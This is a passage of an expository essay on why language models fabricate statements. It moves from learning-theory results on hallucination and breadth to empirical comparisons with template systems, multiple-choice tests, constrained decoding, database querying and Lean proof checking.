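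Allowing the learner to miss a finite number of true strings helps in some cases. In the forbidden-number game, it can propose every number above the largest it has seen. This set eventually contains no falsehood and misses only the unseen true numbers below that point. But even this relaxed goal is impossible for the powers-of-two collection and the regular languages. Kalavasis and colleagues also show that the relaxation does not help if the learner must eventually stop changing its set, as a model does when training ends. The adversary can withhold a number in the set until the learner drops it, then show that number and repeat the process with another, so the set never stops changing.

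### What one labelled falsehood adds

Now suppose the adversary must go through all the numbers and label each one true or false. The learner guesses that every number is true until it sees one labeled false. If that number is 7, the target must be "all but 7". If no number is ever labeled false, the guess was correct from the start, though the learner can never confirm it.

Gold had shown that labels of this kind make every countable collection identifiable. The learner guesses the first candidate on its list that agrees with all the labels so far. Any wrong candidate before the target must disagree with some label, and the learner rejects it when that label appears. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that breadth without errors then becomes possible for every countable collection too. They take this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback, which shows a model bad answers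 as well as good ones.

The support is limited because the theorem assumes that every falsehood eventually receives a label, while human raters see a tiny fraction of what a model might write. One label is enough in the forbidden-number game because there is only one falsehood and the learner knows this. By contrast, labelling an invented birthday as false rules out just that date for that person.

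Negative examples are easier to get from a complete database, because any missing row can be treated as false. The learner in the game cannot use this closed-world assumption, because at every step its examples still lack infinitely many true strings, and the assumption would make it treat them all as false.

### Detecting errors is as hard as identifying the target

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied whether a second program could catch a model's errors if the model can't avoid them by itself. This detector is given true examples and can check whether the model is able to produce any given string. It must eventually determine correctly whether the model can produce anything false. They proved that such a detector exists for exactly those collections that allow identification.

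A detector that can identify the target compares the model's possible outputs with it, checking more strings at each step. If the model can produce a falsehood, the detector will eventually find one.

The proof of the other direction uses a detector to identify the target. The learner treats each candidate on its list as if it were a model and uses the detector to check whether it hallucinates. If 7 is the forbidden number, the adversary rules out "all but 3" by showing 3. "All numbers" fits every example, but the detector eventually reports that it contains a falsehood. The first candidate that fits the examples and passes the detector's check is the target. Since no learner can identify the target in the forbidden-number game, no detector can succeed there either.

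With labelled falsehoods, a detector can detect hallucinations for every countable collection. It reports a hallucination once it finds a string labelled "false" that the model can produce. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong.

Their negative result applies to the game's detector, which must judge the model as a whole from true examples alone. A program can still check a particular sum with a calculator or a particular quotation against its source because, unlike the detector, it has a rule or a record to consult.

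### How many errors buy how much breadth

Exact breadth is a demanding standard, so later work measures the share of the target that a learner names over the whole game. If the strings are ranked, for example by importance, this share is the fraction of the first n true strings that the learner ever names, as n grows. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) recall their earlier proof that, for countable collections, a learner can always reach a share of one half and still stop making errors. No learner can guarantee more, because the adversary can show about half of the strings before the learner names them.

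This is compatible with the impossibility of exact breadth because the count includes everything the learner ever names, however late. A learner can also have a high overall share and still leave large gaps, just as a model might cover most topics well and one hardly at all. The new paper therefore measures coverage within every large region of the target. For some countable collections, a learner that stops making errors cannot guarantee any positive share by this measure. If the strings are points in a space of two or more dimensions, as when researchers represent texts as vectors, a learner that does as well as possible for one target may have to do worse for another.

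*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) also studies countable collections, and gives credit for a string only if the learner names it by a certain step, with earlier deadlines for higher-ranked strings. It found that for some collections, a learner that eventually stops making errors cannot guarantee any positive share, however generous the deadlines are. In the powers-of-two collection, for example, the adversary can show 1 to 5 and then only powers of two for as long as it likes. A learner that must eventually stop making errors has to keep to powers of two in case the limit is 5, so it misses the deadlines for 6, 7, 9 and most other numbers.

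If the learner may keep making errors forever, at a rate that falls toward zero, it can again reach one half, but the deadlines must grow faster than in proportion to rank. For example, if the string ranked i is due by step i², the error rate at step t must fall more slowly than 1/√t, a value that equals 1 in 1,000 at step one million. Because occasional errors are allowed, this learner can try numbers outside the safe set before their deadlines pass.

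The most detailed results on error rates apply only to uncountable collections, which are too large to list. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, proved that for every error rate above zero, up to 100%, there is a collection for which that rate is the lowest achievable. If the target can be any infinite set of numbers, for example, the adversary can make every one of the learner's guesses false by never showing a number the learner has named. The numbers it does show still form a valid target. For countable collections, a learner never needs to make more than a finite number of errors. The languages that a program can define form a countable collection, so we can learn little from these results about how often a real model must err.

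The basic game also assumes perfect examples. Mehrotra and colleagues allow false examples and omissions, and find that generation remains possible for all countable collections if and only if the share of contaminated examples shrinks to zero. Breadth is harder to preserve, because for some collections even very sparse contamination that never stops makes it impossible, unless the examples arrive roughly in order from easy to hard.

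### The argument from computability

A separate argument concludes that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its breadth. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, start from four premises:

1. A language model is a computable function that gives an answer to every prompt.
2. Each prompt has exactly one correct answer, and a computable function f gives it.
3. The model learns only from pairs of prompts and correct answers, and any version of it has learned from finitely many.
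4. The model hallucinates with respect to f if every version of it gets at least one prompt wrong.

They then construct an f that defeats the model, using a method that Georg Cantor devised for comparing infinite sets. Number the prompts 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let version i be the model after training on the first i pairs. Define the correct answer to prompt i as something other than what version i replies. With made-up numbers as answers:

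| | Prompt 0 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Version 1 | 5 | **2** | 9 |
| Version 2 | 5 | 3 | **5** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Each correct answer is one more than the number in bold, so each version is wrong about the prompt with its own number. This definition of the correct answers isn't circular, because version i is trained only on answers that were fixed before it was trained. If the correct answer to prompt i is instead defined to differ from the replies of all versions up to and including i, each version is wrong on every prompt from its own number onward, and so makes infinitely many errors.

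The proof is valid, but it shows only that for any given model, there is some possible truth f that would make its answers wrong, which is less than the title suggests. The actual truth does not depend on what a model replies. A program that adds correctly would be "wrong" in a world where sums differed from its answers, but ordinary arithmetic would not hold there. Xu and colleagues reason that their formal world is part of the real one, so the conclusion carries over. That step fails unless the f they construct describes something people actually ask about.

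Kalavasis and colleagues object that the definition requires a model to identify f exactly, which makes impossibility much easier to prove than under definitions that only require valid outputs. They illustrate this with a sequence of zeros and ones. If either digit may come next, no finite beginning determines the continuation. (They describe the possible functions as uncountable, but Xu and colleagues consider only computable ones, which are countable.)

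Xu and colleagues also name some real tasks that are too hard for any model with limited computing time. One is to list all strings of length n made from two characters. There are 2ⁿ such strings, which is more than a million when n = 20. No model whose computing time grows only as a power of n can complete the list for every n. But a model can say that the list is too long without fabricating anything.

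They concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem for all computable models does not apply to one that receives information from outside its training pairs, for example from a database. The second exception covers most of the methods people use to make models reliable.

Bowen Xu, who argues for inevitability on different grounds, raises further objections. Many prompts have more than one correct answer, and "I don't know" should not count as an error just because it differs from f. Real inputs and outputs also have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and a training set could in theory contain every case.

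A limit on length refutes the claim of infinitely many errors, but this helps little in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens still allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. The forbidden-number game changes in a similar way if the numbers stop at a million. The adversary must then show every true number within a finite time, after which the learner can tell that the remaining numbers are forbidden but has no new true numbers left to give.

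### The argument from generalization

Bowen Xu's own argument also has several steps:

1. A model learns a mapping from inputs to outputs using a finite number of examples, so it must generalize to inputs it has not seen.
2. Many different mappings fit the same examples. By the "no free lunch" theorem of machine learning, none of them is better than another unless one assumes something about the cases to come.
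3. In an open world, future cases need not resemble past ones, and nobody fixes the range of tasks in advance.
4. No way of generalizing can therefore guarantee correct answers, and some of them will be false.

Bertrand Russell's turkey illustrates the third step. Its owner feeds it at the same time every day, and it concludes that this will always happen, but one day it is slaughtered instead.

Xu separates two types of hallucination. In the first, a model contradicts its training data. Developers can in principle correct this, because the data is finite. In the second, the model generalizes wrongly to a new case, and Xu considers these errors inevitable. A second model trained to detect them has the same problem, because it must generalize too. Karbasi and colleagues' positive result is consistent with this, because their detector eventually receives a label for every falsehood and so never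 has to judge an unfamiliar one.

The last step is weak because the first three premises show only that nobody can guarantee correct generalization, not that a model will go wrong, or how often. The turkey could have been right to expect more food. The argument also isn't specific to language models. Xu accepts that people make the same mistakes, and a classifier with a fixed list of answers makes them too when it is given an unfamiliar moth. The argument is about learning from limited experience and doesn't depend on the number of possible outputs.

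### Negligible probability and abstention

A model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still fail rarely. According to Xu's account, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) accept that a model must err on infinitely many inputs, but prove that the probability of meeting one of them can be as close to zero as desired. Suppose a model fails on every question longer than 20 words, and the probability that a question has n words is 1/2ⁿ. The model fails on infinitely many questions, but their total probability is 1/2²⁰, about one in a million.

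The proof requires enough good training data, suitable algorithms and a fixed distribution of inputs. Xu accepts the conclusion when training and test cases share a distribution, but denies that the real world is that consistent. Even if the distribution stayed fixed, there may not be enough data, since many facts, such as the birthdays of private individuals, appear online once or not at all. Suzuki and colleagues' result therefore implies that the obstacle is the data and the training method rather than computability, but it does not show that today's data or methods are good enough.

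Abstention is a more direct reply to the arguments from computability and generalization, because both assume a model that answers. How much coverage the model loses by abstaining depends on what it knows. Suppose the learner in the forbidden-number game may stay silent and names only numbers that it can be certain are true. Any unseen number might be the forbidden one, so the learner never names one and has no coverage, although it makes no errors.

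Now suppose someone tells it that the forbidden number, if there is one, is below 100. It can then safely name 100, 101, 102 and so on without seeing any examples. The set of possible outputs is still infinite, and so is the set of true numbers it can name, but this rule guarantees that every number from 100 upward is true.

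## Do fabrications come from open outputs or from learning?

In the forbidden-number game, one rule about where the falsehood could lie made infinitely many outputs safe. A large output space therefore doesn't produce false statements by itself. But language models differ from databases and expert systems in other ways too, since they learn from data and usually write without anything checking the result. Each difference suggests an explanation, and each explanation makes a prediction:

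1. Fabrication comes from the open output space. A system limited to a fixed list should then not fabricate.
2. Fabrication comes from learning from finite data. A program that has learned nothing should then not fabricate.
3. Fabrication comes from having to answer without a validity check. A system in that position should then fabricate whether or not it has learned anything, and whether it picks from a list or writes freely.

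An ordinary chatbot meets all three conditions, so we can't tell from its mistakes which one matters. Systems that lack one of the conditions are more useful for finding out.

### SCIgen, a program that invents papers

In 2005, three MIT students spent a week or two building SCIgen, a program that generates computer science papers with graphs, figures and citations. MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals* compares it to the fill-in-the-blank game Mad Libs, because it inserts buzzwords such as "Byzantine fault tolerance" into ready-made sentences. The program's aim, according to its web page as quoted in Durusau's *SCIgen* (2013), is "to maximize amusement, rather than coherence".

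SCIgen learned nothing from examples. Its authors wrote a context-free grammar by hand, which is a set of rules that each replace a placeholder with words or further placeholders, whatever surrounds it. A made-up rule for titles might read:

TITLE → A Methodology for the ADJECTIVE NOUN of TOPIC and TOPIC

With 20 adjectives, 20 nouns and 50 topics, this rule yields 20 × 20 × 50 × 50 = 1,000,000 titles. Adding one of 100 surnames and one of ten years gives a billion references, nearly all to papers that don't exist. The program's most famous paper, "Rooter: A Methodology for the Typical Unification of Access Points and Redundancy", has a title of the same form. A conference known for loose standards accepted it without review.

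*Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text* (2010) describes SCIgen papers as practically indistinguishable from human-written ones until someone with the right background tries to understand them. In *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* (2021), Cabanac and Labbé found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. The publishers had retracted 12 and silently removed 34. Some fraudsters had replaced the program's invented references with genuine ones to manipulate citation counts.

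Many of SCIgen's sentences are too muddled to be true or false, but each of its references gives an author, a title and a year, and a reader can confirm that no such paper exists. These references are fabrications from a program that had no training data, so the second explanation's prediction is wrong.

SCIgen was designed to produce nonsense, so it provides little evidence about how often learning causes errors in a more serious system. But its grammar contains the form of a reference and no list of the papers that exist, a weakness that language models share to a lesser degree.

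### Reports written from a table

A program can also fill blanks without inventing anything. *Comparing Computational Architectures for Automated Journalism* (2022) describes one that reports earthquakes in Brazil. It receives a record with a town (Arapiraca), a magnitude (1.7), a depth (10 km) and the name of the centre that detected the quake. It puts these values into a fixed sentence, and writes nothing if no new earthquake occurs.

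With 5,000 towns, 90 magnitudes and 700 depths, the program can produce 315 million versions of a single sentence pattern, and on any given day nearly all of them are false. It avoids the false ones by copying every value from the record, with no separate step to check for them. If it chose the town, magnitude and depth at random instead, it would invent earthquakes as readily as SCIgen invents papers, although it would have the same number of possible outputs and would still have learned nothing.

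The third explanation therefore needs a correction. A system doesn't need a validity check if each of its statements comes from a record or a rule.

A program that writes from records can still repeat errors in them. In 2017 Quakebot, a program at the *Los Angeles Times* that writes stories from US Geological Survey alerts, reported a large earthquake off California that had not happened. According to the Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake*, researchers had been relocating the epicentre of a 1925 earthquake and somehow set off an alert. The newspaper retracted its story 20 minutes later. The story wasn't a fabrication, because Quakebot had repeated an error from its source. CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* notes that the alert gave a date in the near future, which a simple validity check would have caught.

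Human-written rules can be wrong too. Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, recommend templates and rules as the most reliable way to generate standalone text, because they "do not suffer from hallucination". But they add that any kind of system can depart from the truth when it has to interpret its input or choose which facts to include. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025) found several hallucinations in the output of a rule-based program. It suggests they were caused by mistakes in the rules and in the machine-written examples used to develop them.

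*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) also compared learned models with rules, using neural networks and a simple template program to write basketball reports from the same tables of statistics. The networks wrote fluent reports but were significantly worse than the template program at selecting and conveying the right facts.

Lango and Dušek (2025) made a more recent comparison in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*. They had language models write and test rule-based Python programs that turn facts such as "Chopin, birthplace, Poland" into sentences. The finished programs ran without a language model. Six experts judged 100 texts from each of three systems. Separately, a language model looked for facts that the data didn't support, both in texts based on correct data and in texts based on data with the names switched.

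| System | Major hallucinations, experts | Unsupported facts, correct data | Unsupported facts, switched names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by GPT-4.1 | 0% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.3, prompted | 5% | 2.7% | 20.9% |
| BART, trained on the task | 40% | 52.7% | 61.3% |

The rule-based system produced no hallucinations in 100 texts, but its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The automatic judge also raised some false alarms, probably including most of those on the rule-based texts, so small differences in its results are weak evidence. Llama's increase is harder to dismiss, because the model strayed from the data much more often when the data contradicted what it had learned about the world. Some of its additions may have been true, in which case they were unfaithful to the source but not fabrications.

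Learning clearly contributed to those departures. But learned models also wrote the rule-based programs, and the experts found no invented facts in those programs' output. The difference is that a fixed procedure now takes each value from the data.

### The cases side by side

| System | Learned from data? | Open output space? | Support or check for each statement | Does it fabricate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
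| Airline database | no | no | proof from stored rows | no, apart from unfounded denials |
| MYCIN | no | no | rules and reported facts | no, but its diagnoses can be wrong |
| Earthquake templates | no | yes | the record that fills the blanks | no, but they repeat errors in the data |
| SCIgen | no | yes | none | yes |
| Classifier of pets' birthdays | yes | no | none | yes |
| Program that reprints error-free training texts | yes | no | the stored text | no |
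| Language model alone | yes | yes | none | yes |
| Language model limited to proofs that a checker accepts | yes | yes | the proof checker | not in the proofs |

The program that reprints its training texts is an example from Kalai and colleagues, who use it to show that a language model can avoid errors by failing to match the whole distribution of text, which is its task. The program has learned from finite data, if only by memorizing, and it never outputs a false statement.

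In this table, neither learning nor openness determines whether a system fabricates. The pet-birthday classifier chooses among only 365 dates and still makes them up, which contradicts the first explanation. All three systems that fabricate lack support for their statements, as the third explanation predicts once it is extended to include records and rules.

That agreement is less informative than it looks, because a fabrication is by definition a statement that nothing supports. A system that ties every statement to adequate support therefore can't fabricate, whatever its other properties. The table doesn't show why a language model lacks such support, or how often its unsupported statements are false. Finding out requires experiments that give the same model the same questions under different conditions.

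### The same questions with and without options

Multiple-choice questions give a language model a short list of possible answers. Removing the options turns the same questions into open ones, but a fair comparison has to allow for lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly among C options on the rest, its score is p = k + (1 − k)/C. Therefore

k = (p − 1/C) / (1 − 1/C)

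With four options, a score of 70% corresponds to 60% after correction.

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 12 models from six providers on 2,576 medical exam questions in both forms. Another model compared the free answers with the answer key, and a human expert agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 670 calculation problems about the atmosphere. In the open version, each model had to write a program that computed the answer. The figures below count any result within 20% of the correct one as correct.

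| Study and model | With four options | Corrected for chance | Without options | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nananukul and Kejriwal, average of 12 models | 82.3% | 76.4% | 50.9% | 25.5 points |
| Ran and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 points |
| Ran and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 points |
| Ran and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 points |

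So blind guessing accounts for about six points of the drop in the medical study. Models can also improve their guesses by ruling out some options. If they could always rule out two of the four, the corrected medical score would be 64.6%, still nearly 14 points above the score without options.

Other differences account for part of the remaining gap. Some medical questions may have several defensible answers without the options. In the atmospheric study, 19 of the 67 problem templates had faulty answer keys, and removing those templates narrowed the corrected gap to between 12 and 27 points. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* reports a similar test on 850 pairs of news questions, in which accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to about 70% without them, before any correction for chance.

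Models thus make many more errors when the output space is open, as we would expect from the first explanation, although these studies count all wrong answers, not only fabrications. But a list of options also gives the model information, because one of the four answers is right. Ran and colleagues saw this in the responses. On problems where a model's program gave a badly wrong number, the same model often reached the same number in the multiple-choice version and then picked the nearest option. In the clearest cases, it wrote that its result wasn't on the list. The list served as a crude validity check and supplied a replacement answer.

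The medical options also carried information about the questions. From the options alone, the strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions, perhaps because those questions were in their training data. Models scored higher on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points with options and 14.5 points without. The larger gap without options suggests that free answers depend more than multiple-choice answers on what a model has already learned, although some questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct.

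### Longer lists, and lists without a right answer

If the number of possible outputs mattered by itself, models should make more errors when they choose from a longer list. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) merged the options from groups of five questions about the same passage into one list of 20 and asked models to match each question with its answer. On QuALITY, a test about long passages, accuracy fell by 3 points for the strongest model and by 24 for two of the weaker ones.

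They then kept the list at the same length but replaced every wrong option with a correct answer to a question about some other passage. All 11 models scored at least as well as they had with four options per question. A longer list lowered scores only when it added plausible wrong answers. An open output space carries the same risk because it contains a great many plausible wrong answers.

In a further test, Eltahir and colleagues deleted two of the five correct answers from each list and told the models that they could reply "none". The output set was still closed, but for two questions in every group, any answer a model chose from the list would be false.

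| Model | Answered anyway, merged list | Answered anyway, separate questions with "none of these" as an option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 67.7% | 33.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8% | 45.7% |

Seven of the eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered 87–100% of the unanswerable questions on the merged lists. Limiting these models to a fixed list didn't stop them from giving false answers unsupported by the passage.

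Printing "none of these" among the options helped every model, but that version also returned to separate questions with shorter lists, so the printed option may not explain all of the improvement. The change also made ten of the 11 models decline more questions that had an answer. The researchers turned off extended reasoning wherever they could, and rates might differ with it on.

Writing a refusal seems to be even harder than selecting one. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested two versions of a Qwen model on material corrupted to different degrees. At the heaviest level of corruption, where the models should have declined to answer, they scored 57–72% when a refusal was among the options and 8–22% when they had to write one themselves.

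Models often fail to choose "None of the above" even when it is printed as an option and is correct. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) replaced correct answers with "None of the above", and accuracy fell from about 63.2% to 28.5%, close to blind guessing if there are four options. Further training on such questions raised it to 57.7%. *None of the Others* (2025) made a similar change and found that models lost between 10% and 92.5% of their original accuracy, with some doing worse than chance. It suggests that models learned from their training data that "none of the others" is rarely correct. If so, the pressure to give an answer comes partly from learning.

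### Recognizing an invented reference

A model sometimes has the information it needs to reject its own false statement. Agrawal (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested this with invented books and articles. The method works without any outside source:

1. Ask a model for references on a topic.
2. Ask the same model further questions about each reference, such as who wrote it.
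3. Compare the answers. If the author lists disagree, treat the reference as invented.

The models, including GPT-4, often named authors inconsistently for invented works and accurately for real ones. Kalai and colleagues cite other research showing that a model's internal activations also contain signals about whether a statement is accurate.

A model can, without contradiction, produce a statement that it would label false. It generates text by choosing among candidates, and it can choose one without first checking whether it is true. The model that gave all 365 dates the same small probability would label each date an error, but it would still give one if it had to answer.

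When a model invents a reference and then fails to confirm it, its training is the same both times, so gaps in what it learned can't be the whole reason the reference appears in the answer. The lack of a check explains that better. Learning still limits what a check by the model can achieve. Inconsistent answers can reveal that the model guessed, but it still can't give the right answer if it never learned it. Open output matters too, because asking "Is this real?" reduces a vast range of possible answers to two labels.

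However, models aren't reliable judges of whether a statement is true. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) turned multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, into true-or-false questions, and GPT-4o's score fell from 84.7% to 59.5%. One small model scored 30.3%, below the 50% expected from random guessing on single statements, so the formula for multiple choice doesn't apply directly to these scores. A model will also consistently confirm a falsehood it has learned well.

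Invented references remain common even though most are easy to check against an index. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) cites a count of more than 4,000 of them in studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Some mix real and invented details, and finding those requires comparing several fields, such as the author, year and title. A validity check existed in every case, but apparently nobody applied it before publication.

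### Are language models indifferent to truth?

Some philosophers blame fabrications on what language models are designed to do. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, borrow the term "bullshit" from Harry Frankfurt. In Frankfurt's account, a liar tries to hide the truth, while a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. Bullshit therefore "need not be false", as Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt. Hicks and colleagues distinguish a weak sense, which requires only indifference to the truth, from a strong one, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They argue that language models clearly meet at least one of these definitions. They write that models are "not designed to represent the world at all", in a sentence that McKissock (2025) quotes with approval in *Hallucinations Are Inherent to AI*.

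That is right about SCIgen, whose citations don't depend on whether the papers exist, but less accurate about language models. Pretraining rewards imitating text, but much of that text describes real things, so whether a paper exists does affect what a model writes about it. Agrawal's method works only because of this. Post-training often rewards correct answers directly, too.

Indifference to the truth doesn't explain fabrication either, since the earthquake program is also indifferent and doesn't invent earthquakes. The view of Hicks and colleagues is more convincing as a warning to readers that fluent text is not evidence that its claims are supported.

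In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge objects to the consequences of calling language models' output bullshit and to the account of function behind the term. Routledge distinguishes several philosophical models of what it means for a thing to have a function, and proposes a different analogy for language models. Routledge also argues that the term is counterproductive in education because it conflicts with the current consensus on good teaching and undermines efforts to reduce harm. That may be a good reason to avoid the word in schools, but it doesn't show that the description is false.

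### What the comparison leaves unsettled

A system can fabricate without having learned anything, as SCIgen does, and with only 365 possible outputs, as the pet classifier does. The fabricating systems all answer when they have no support for the answer and nothing checks it. Learning and openness mainly affect how often such answers are false. A model that has learned more needs to guess less, and one with fewer plausible false answers to choose from is less likely to pick one.

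It is harder to say how much open outputs and learning each contribute to fabrication in a real language model. Adding answer options to a question limits the possible outputs, but it also guarantees that the right answer is present, offers hints and makes grading easier. Deleting the right answer from the options is a cleaner test because it removes that guarantee while keeping the outputs limited. However, the models tested this way have also had training that may discourage them from answering "none". Lango and Dušek's rule-based programs differ from Llama in two ways, since they run without a learned model and copy their values from the data, so the gap between them and Llama can't be attributed to either difference alone.

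Openness and the lack of support are also connected, because nobody can store a record to support every sentence a language model might write, as the designers of a flight database can for its answers. The open output space may therefore cause fabrication indirectly, by making outputs hard to support and check.

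## Having a database or proof checker decide what a model may assert

A database or a set of formal rules can still control part of what a language model asserts. A program can use a list of real names to limit the words available to the model. It can also have the model write a database query, then take the answer from the result. In mathematics, the model can write a proof without restrictions, and a separate program then accepts or rejects it.

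### Removing words that lead off the list

In constrained decoding, a program removes every token that would lead outside a permitted list or grammar before the model picks its next token. A grammar might allow only well-formed dates. But SCIgen's made-up references are also well formed, so a list of things that exist gives more protection than a grammar.

An early example is GENRE, from *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (2020), which responds to a piece of text with the title of a relevant Wikipedia article. It writes the title token by token:

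1. In advance, a program arranges all the titles in a prefix tree. Titles that begin with the same tokens share a branch, which splits where they differ.
2. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, as usual.
3. The program finds the current position in the tree and removes every token that no title has at that point.
4. The model continues with one of the remaining tokens until it completes a title.

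Wikipedia had about six million titles, and the tree took up about 600 megabytes. A title averages about six tokens, so the system can choose among millions of titles in a few steps.

The method guarantees that every output is an existing title, but not that it is the right one. Suppose a model had to choose from a list of real dissertations when asked for Kalai's. It could no longer invent "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", but it could still give the title of someone else's dissertation. If 97% of its probability had been on titles that don't exist, the program would discard that 97% and scale up the remaining 3% to total 100%, much as softmax makes a classifier's probabilities for "cat" and "dog" total 100% even when the image shows an airplane.

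Removing tokens one step at a time can also change which title is most likely. Suppose the list contains only two made-up titles, "Boosting with Noise" and "Games and Learning". The model gives "Boosting" a probability of 90% as the first word and "Games" 10%. After "Boosting", it gives only 1% to "with Noise", because most of the probability goes to continuations that aren't on the list. After "Games", it gives 50% to "and Learning".

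| Title | Model's own probability | Probability after removing tokens step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting with Noise | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% | 90% |
| Games and Learning | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% | 10% |

The model assigns the second title more than five times the probability of the first, but the constrained system usually produces the first. GENRE reduces this risk with beam search, which keeps several partial titles, for example ten, and compares them as it extends them.

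A knowledge graph can extend the constraint from names to facts. It stores facts as links, such as "Marie Curie – born in – Warsaw", and a program can restrict a model to links that the graph contains. This guarantees that the link a model uses is in the graph, but the link may not answer the question. Suppose the graph records that Curie was born in Warsaw and worked in Paris, but has nothing about her death. If someone asks where she died, a model that has to answer from these links might reply "Warsaw", although she died in Passy, in the French Alps.

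### Letting the database answer

In the second design, the model supplies no facts. It receives a question and a description of the database's tables, and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for this purpose. The database runs the query and returns the result. Suppose a passenger asks the airline's system from Reiter's example, "Which flights go to Vancouver?", and the model writes:

```
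SELECT flight FROM flights WHERE origin = 'Vancouver'
```

The database returns flight 101. The query is valid, and the row behind the answer is true, but flight 101 goes from Vancouver to New York. The model should have written "destination" instead of "origin", which would have returned flight 203 from Toronto to Vancouver. Sound query answering guarantees that the result follows from the stored data and the query, but not that the query means the same as the question. The passenger can notice the mistake if the system shows the whole row, but not from "101" alone.

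Researchers usually measure such systems by execution accuracy, which *EntSQL* (2026) defines as counting a query as correct if it returns the same results as a reference query, in any order. This measure can count a wrong query as correct. For example, in the airline's table, "flights to Vancouver" and "flights from Toronto" both return flight 203. *BADGER* (2026) mentions running both queries on several test databases as a remedy. If one of these also had a flight from Toronto to Boston, the two results would differ.

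In a small pilot for *ESQ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Oracle databases, GPT-4o-mini wrote queries for 46 questions. The database ran 45 of them without error, but 17 of those returned the wrong result. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so the pilot illustrates this kind of failure better than it shows how often it happens now.

*Agentic Jackal* (2026) studies JQL, the query language of the project-tracking program Jira. It reports that language models given one attempt scored over 90% when the request closely followed the wording of the query, but below 30% when it was paraphrased.

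Company databases are also harder for models to query than the tidy ones in older tests. *Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization* (2026) cites accuracy of 91% on Spider, a standard academic test, and 17–21% on Spider 2.0, which uses large business databases. The lower figures come from early evaluations of Spider 2.0, and newer models probably do better. *BenchPress* (2025) describes a similar drop on another set of real business queries. The questions in *EntSQL* can also depend on information outside the database, such as a company's private rules and reporting conventions. If a company's reporting year ends in March, a query for "last year's revenue" that uses January to December will return an accurate total for the wrong months.

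### Proofs that a program can check

In both designs, the system can return only what someone has stored or what a query can derive from it. A proof checker allows much more freedom. Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs, and its kernel is a program that checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Lean's shared library holds nearly 300,000 theorems, which new proofs can use.

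When a language model writes the proof, the safest procedure runs as follows, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*:

1. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem as a formal statement and leaves the proof blank.
2. The model submits a file with the same statement and a proof.
3. A tool called Comparator confirms that the two statements match exactly, including every definition they use, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
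4. Several independently written kernels check the proof.

The kernels can check the proof without information about how the model found it or how often the model failed. If Lean's logic is consistent, a false statement has no proof, so the kernels should reject every attempt to prove one.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polyhedra, flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A shape's diameter is the largest number of edges you need to get from one corner to another by the shortest route, which for a cube is three. Hirsch asked whether the diameter of a shape with n sides in d dimensions is always at most n − d, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, with a diameter of 1.05(n − d). The polynomial version claimed only that some polynomial in n and d limits the diameter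 of every such shape, and the AI-generated proof shows that no polynomial is large enough. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Gil Kalai (2026) recalls leading a group of mathematicians who tried to settle the polynomial version in 2010.

In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepts the result without having looked at the proof, because it has a Lean certificate. Nobody could confirm the result by counting edges. According to an AI model Huiberts consulted, the smallest shape in the construction has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. Huiberts mentions no certificate for that figure, so it has less support than the theorem.

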